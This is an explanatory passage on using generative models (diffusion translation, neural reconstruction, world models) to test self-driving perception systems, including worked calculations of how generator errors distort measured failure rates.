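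A vehicle about the size of a toy car completed 9 of 10 indoor runs with the translation, compared with 8 of 10 with a network trained with domain randomisation. A larger vehicle completed 9 of 10 runs on a straight outdoor path with the translation, compared with 6 of 10 with domain randomisation. With only ten runs each, even the outdoor difference could be due to chance. The larger vehicle's computer ran about six noise-removal steps per second. Even if one step per image were enough, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 2 metres between images.

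The translation makes simulated tests more relevant, since the driving network now receives similar images in simulation and in the real world. But the translator has become part of the system under test, and it can make dangerous errors. It removes reflections, textures and the boundaries between boxes because the simulator lacks them, and it might also remove an unfamiliar obstacle. It can also add objects that aren't there. With 30 noise-removal steps, one model added a basketball hoop and players to the scene. Samak and colleagues mention safeguards against such errors only as future work.

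### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction keeps the appearance of a recorded drive and lets the camera move. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives every point in space a colour and an opacity. To calculate a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it. With opacities a₁, a₂, … and colours c₁, c₂, …, the pixel is

C = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

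Neural rendering trains a network until the pixels it produces match the recorded images. Gaussian splatting, a faster technique, replaces the network with a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs. NeuRAD uses neural rendering for driving scenes, and SplatAD uses Gaussian splatting to produce camera and lidar data in real time. UniSim, as Baresi and colleagues describe it, turns the log of a single drive into a closed-loop simulation for several sensors.

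A street reconstructed from a recording includes the mud, the patched asphalt and the odd shop window without anyone having to model them. The labels come from the recording too. If people have marked each car with a 3D box, geometry gives the position of that box in any new view.

Reconstructing a scene from images is difficult because different scenes can produce the same pixel. A pixel of brightness 65 could come from a wall of brightness 65, or from a wall of brightness 50 behind a faint haze with an opacity of 0.1 and a brightness of 200, because 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = 65. Both match the recorded image perfectly from the original position, but from the side the haze appears as a smudge in the air. Other recorded views can rule out the wrong explanation, but a car that drives straight ahead sees most things from similar angles.

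Errors in distance have a similar effect. If the reconstruction places an object at distance d + e instead of d and the camera moves sideways by m, the object shifts in the image by approximately

f · m · e / d²

pixels from where it should be. For the camera used earlier, with f = 960, an object 20 metres away and an error of half a metre, moving 10 centimetres produces an error of 0.1 pixels. Moving one lane over, by 3.5 metres, produces an error of about 4 pixels, enough to break up the edges of a distant car. The new position also reveals surfaces that the recording never showed, such as the road behind a parked van, and the software has to guess them.

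In closed-loop tests, a vehicle that drives well stays close to the recorded path, where the images are best. If it swerves away, the images get worse just as its behaviour becomes interesting, and the worse images may cause further errors.

Moving other road users has the same limits. Woodlief and colleagues found in 2022 that the leading technique could produce very realistic images but could move objects only a few metres and rotate them only a few degrees. It could remove a car only if another frame showed the space behind it. Newer systems may allow larger changes, but they still need information about what the camera didn't see. In a table comparing their method with others, Samak and colleagues rate both NeRF and Gaussian splatting as very good for image quality and very poor for generalisation.

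A reconstruction also keeps the lighting of the day it was recorded. Its fitted colours include shadows and reflections, so a street recorded at noon still has noon shadows when the tester sets the simulated time to 6 p.m. To change them, the software would have to separate the colour of each surface from the light that fell on it. The recording contains only the product of the two, so a dark patch could be a shadow or fresh asphalt. A tester can instead record the street again under each kind of light, but needs the right weather each time.

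### Generating the drive itself

A world model needs no recording of the particular street. It is a network that has learned from many drives how sensor data change over time. In probability notation, it samples the next image from

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, u, c),

where u is the ego vehicle's action, such as steering left, and c is any further instruction, such as a text or a road layout. The system under test chooses the action, the model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. DriveGAN, an early example, gives users control over the weather, the background and the objects. DriveDreamer and GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve developed, use diffusion.

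World models can vary everything at once, including the shapes of cars and the clothes of pedestrians. But they contain no separate record of the scene. In a simulator, a cyclist who passes behind a bus still has coordinates and will reappear on the other side. A world model has to infer from earlier images that she should reappear. If each new image had a 0.1% chance of losing or changing an important object, a 20-second drive at 10 images per second would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of containing such an error.

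Baresi and colleagues consider such models unsuitable for testing whole driving systems. They argue that the models learn physics from data with hardly any crashes, so a generated collision may not behave like a real one. The argument is plausible, but they are proposing a competing method and did not measure how often generated collisions are wrong. Their own method can also get the physics wrong, because it leaves the physics to a simulator that doesn't account for weather added to the images. A road repainted with ice would be no more slippery than before, so the researchers excluded snow and rain.

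A tester using a world model needs to know how often the generated scene matches the request and whether a driving system makes the same errors in it as on the road. Because developers of these models tend to show selected videos, both measurements must come from people who choose the scenes independently of the developer.

In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Song, Ye and colleagues reviewed 91 studies, including work with language models, GANs and diffusion models. They conclude that generative AI is remarkably good at producing the scenarios testers want, but they also list 27 kinds of limitation. Common ones are flawed outputs, weak performance on cases that are underrepresented in the training data, trouble with complex or specialised tasks, and heavy computing demands. The count doesn't show how often each limitation occurs.

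### How a few wrong labels distort the result

Generated images don't need perfect labels to be useful, but the labels must be much more reliable than the detector. Let p be the share of correctly generated images on which the detector misses a cyclist, and let q be the share of images from which the generator has left her out. If the detector never reports a cyclist who isn't there, the measured failure rate is

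q + (1 − q) · p.

Images from an imperfect generator reveal less about a detector as the detector improves. Suppose the generator omits the cyclist from 1% of images. If the detector misses the cyclist in 20% of the others, the measured miss rate is 20.8%, which is close enough. If the detector misses the cyclist in only 0.1% of the others, the measured rate is 1.1%, and ten out of eleven apparent failures are caused by the generator's omissions.

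A tester can have another network check whether the cyclist is there, but this introduces the opposite error, an underestimate of the failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 images lack the cyclist and the detector misses her in 60 of the other 950, the true failure rate is 6.3%. Without a check, the tester counts 110 failures, or 11%. If the checking network correctly discards the 50 images without her, but also discards 45 of the 60 real failures because it can't find her either, 905 images remain with 15 failures, or 1.7%.

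People can resolve many of these cases. Woodlief and colleagues needed only a few seconds to judge whether an image was plausible, so inspecting 110 images takes minutes. A tester has to look only at the apparent failures. Checking them stops engineers from trying to fix errors that the detector never made, but it can't reveal an image that passed for the wrong reason, such as one in which the generator changed a cyclist's dark clothes to yellow.

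The accuracy a label needs depends on the requirement. If a generator replaces a car 160 pixels wide with one 200 pixels wide at the same height and position, the old box has an IoU of 0.8 with the new car, above the usual threshold of 0.5. If it moves a lane marking by 40 pixels, every point on the old label is outside the 20-pixel tolerance used for lane detectors. The same generator could therefore be accurate enough to test a car detector but not a lane detector.

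### A program for the layout, a generator for the appearance

The methods can be combined so that each does what it does best. A Scenic program can fix the layout, a simulator can render it, and a generator can supply the appearance. One test would run like this:

1. The Scenic program samples a description s, for example a cyclist on a crossing 12 metres ahead.
2. The simulator renders the image R(s), along with a map of the distances and a mask for each object.
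3. The generator G repaints the image under the control of the mask and the distances. It also receives a text c, such as "low sun, wet road", and random noise z.
4. A filter compares the objects in the new image with the masks.
5. The perception system processes the result, and a program compares its output with the label from s.

The image is now x = G(R(s), c, z) instead of R(s). A tester can keep s fixed and change z to produce many images of the same arrangement. These images sample part of the variety in I(s), which neither the simulator nor scene-graph coverage could represent. Baresi and colleagues built most of this process, but they used the simulators' own tracks and scenarios rather than Scenic programs. They expect their method to work with existing scenario generators without modification.

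The combination loses some of the simulator's control. If a tester moves the cyclist by a metre in an ordinary simulator, little else changes. A diffusion model may also change the cyclist's jacket, the sky and the houses, even if it starts from the same noise, because all the pixels influence one another as it removes the noise. A comparison like the nine variations of the car that squeezeDet detected as three would therefore need many images for each setting to average out the accidental differences.

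Searching also becomes harder. VerifAI's Bayesian optimisation assumes that neighbouring points have similar scores, which is reasonable for a car's position but not for an image generator's random seed, since seeds 41 and 42 give unrelated images. A sampler can still search over the layout and treat the text prompts as a list of options, as the bandit sampler treats its buckets. It would then have to try several seeds for each combination of layout and prompt and use the failure rate as the score.

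The tester must also decide how much the mask protects. If the cyclist's pixels stay fixed, her label stays correct, but she always looks like the simulator's model. If the generator can repaint her within her outline, her clothes can vary. If it can also change the outline, she can carry a ladder or push the bicycle, but her bounding box may no longer fit and the correct label may now be "pedestrian". A cautious tester could start with the strictest setting and relax it gradually, checking a sample of images by eye each time.

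### What the training images leave out

An image generator can depict far more than a simulator's assets can, but it is still limited by its training images. This is clearest for pasted objects. Cityscapes has no label for crashed cars, so Woodlief and colleagues couldn't deliberately add a crashed car to an image. Similarly, a network that has learned snow and rain from videos can't be expected to produce a sandstorm.

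Diffusion models trained on general collections of images can produce a much wider range of scenes, including combinations of things that appear only separately in their training images. A prompt for a horse on a motorway at night may well produce one, although few people have photographed such a scene. But the horse may not look like a real one in the headlights of an approaching car, especially if the training images show horses mainly in daylight and so contain little information about how they look at night.

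Conditions that are rare in a generator's training data are also rare in its output. If a generator reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, a condition found in one of 100,000 training images would have only about a 1% chance of appearing at all in a set of 1,000 generated images. Naming the condition in the text prompt solves this, provided the model can depict it and the tester thinks of it. Writing "drops on the lens" is also much easier than programming a model of water on glass.

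A generator and a detector trained on the same recordings may also share a gap. If those recordings contain no wheelchair users, the detector can't recognise them reliably and the generator seldom draws them, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. Photographs from another source can reveal it. For example, a tester could generate images of the unusual objects in the *CODA* dataset and compare what the detector misses in the generated images with what it misses in the real photographs. If the detector finds the generated dogs but misses the real ones, the generated dogs are too easy to detect.
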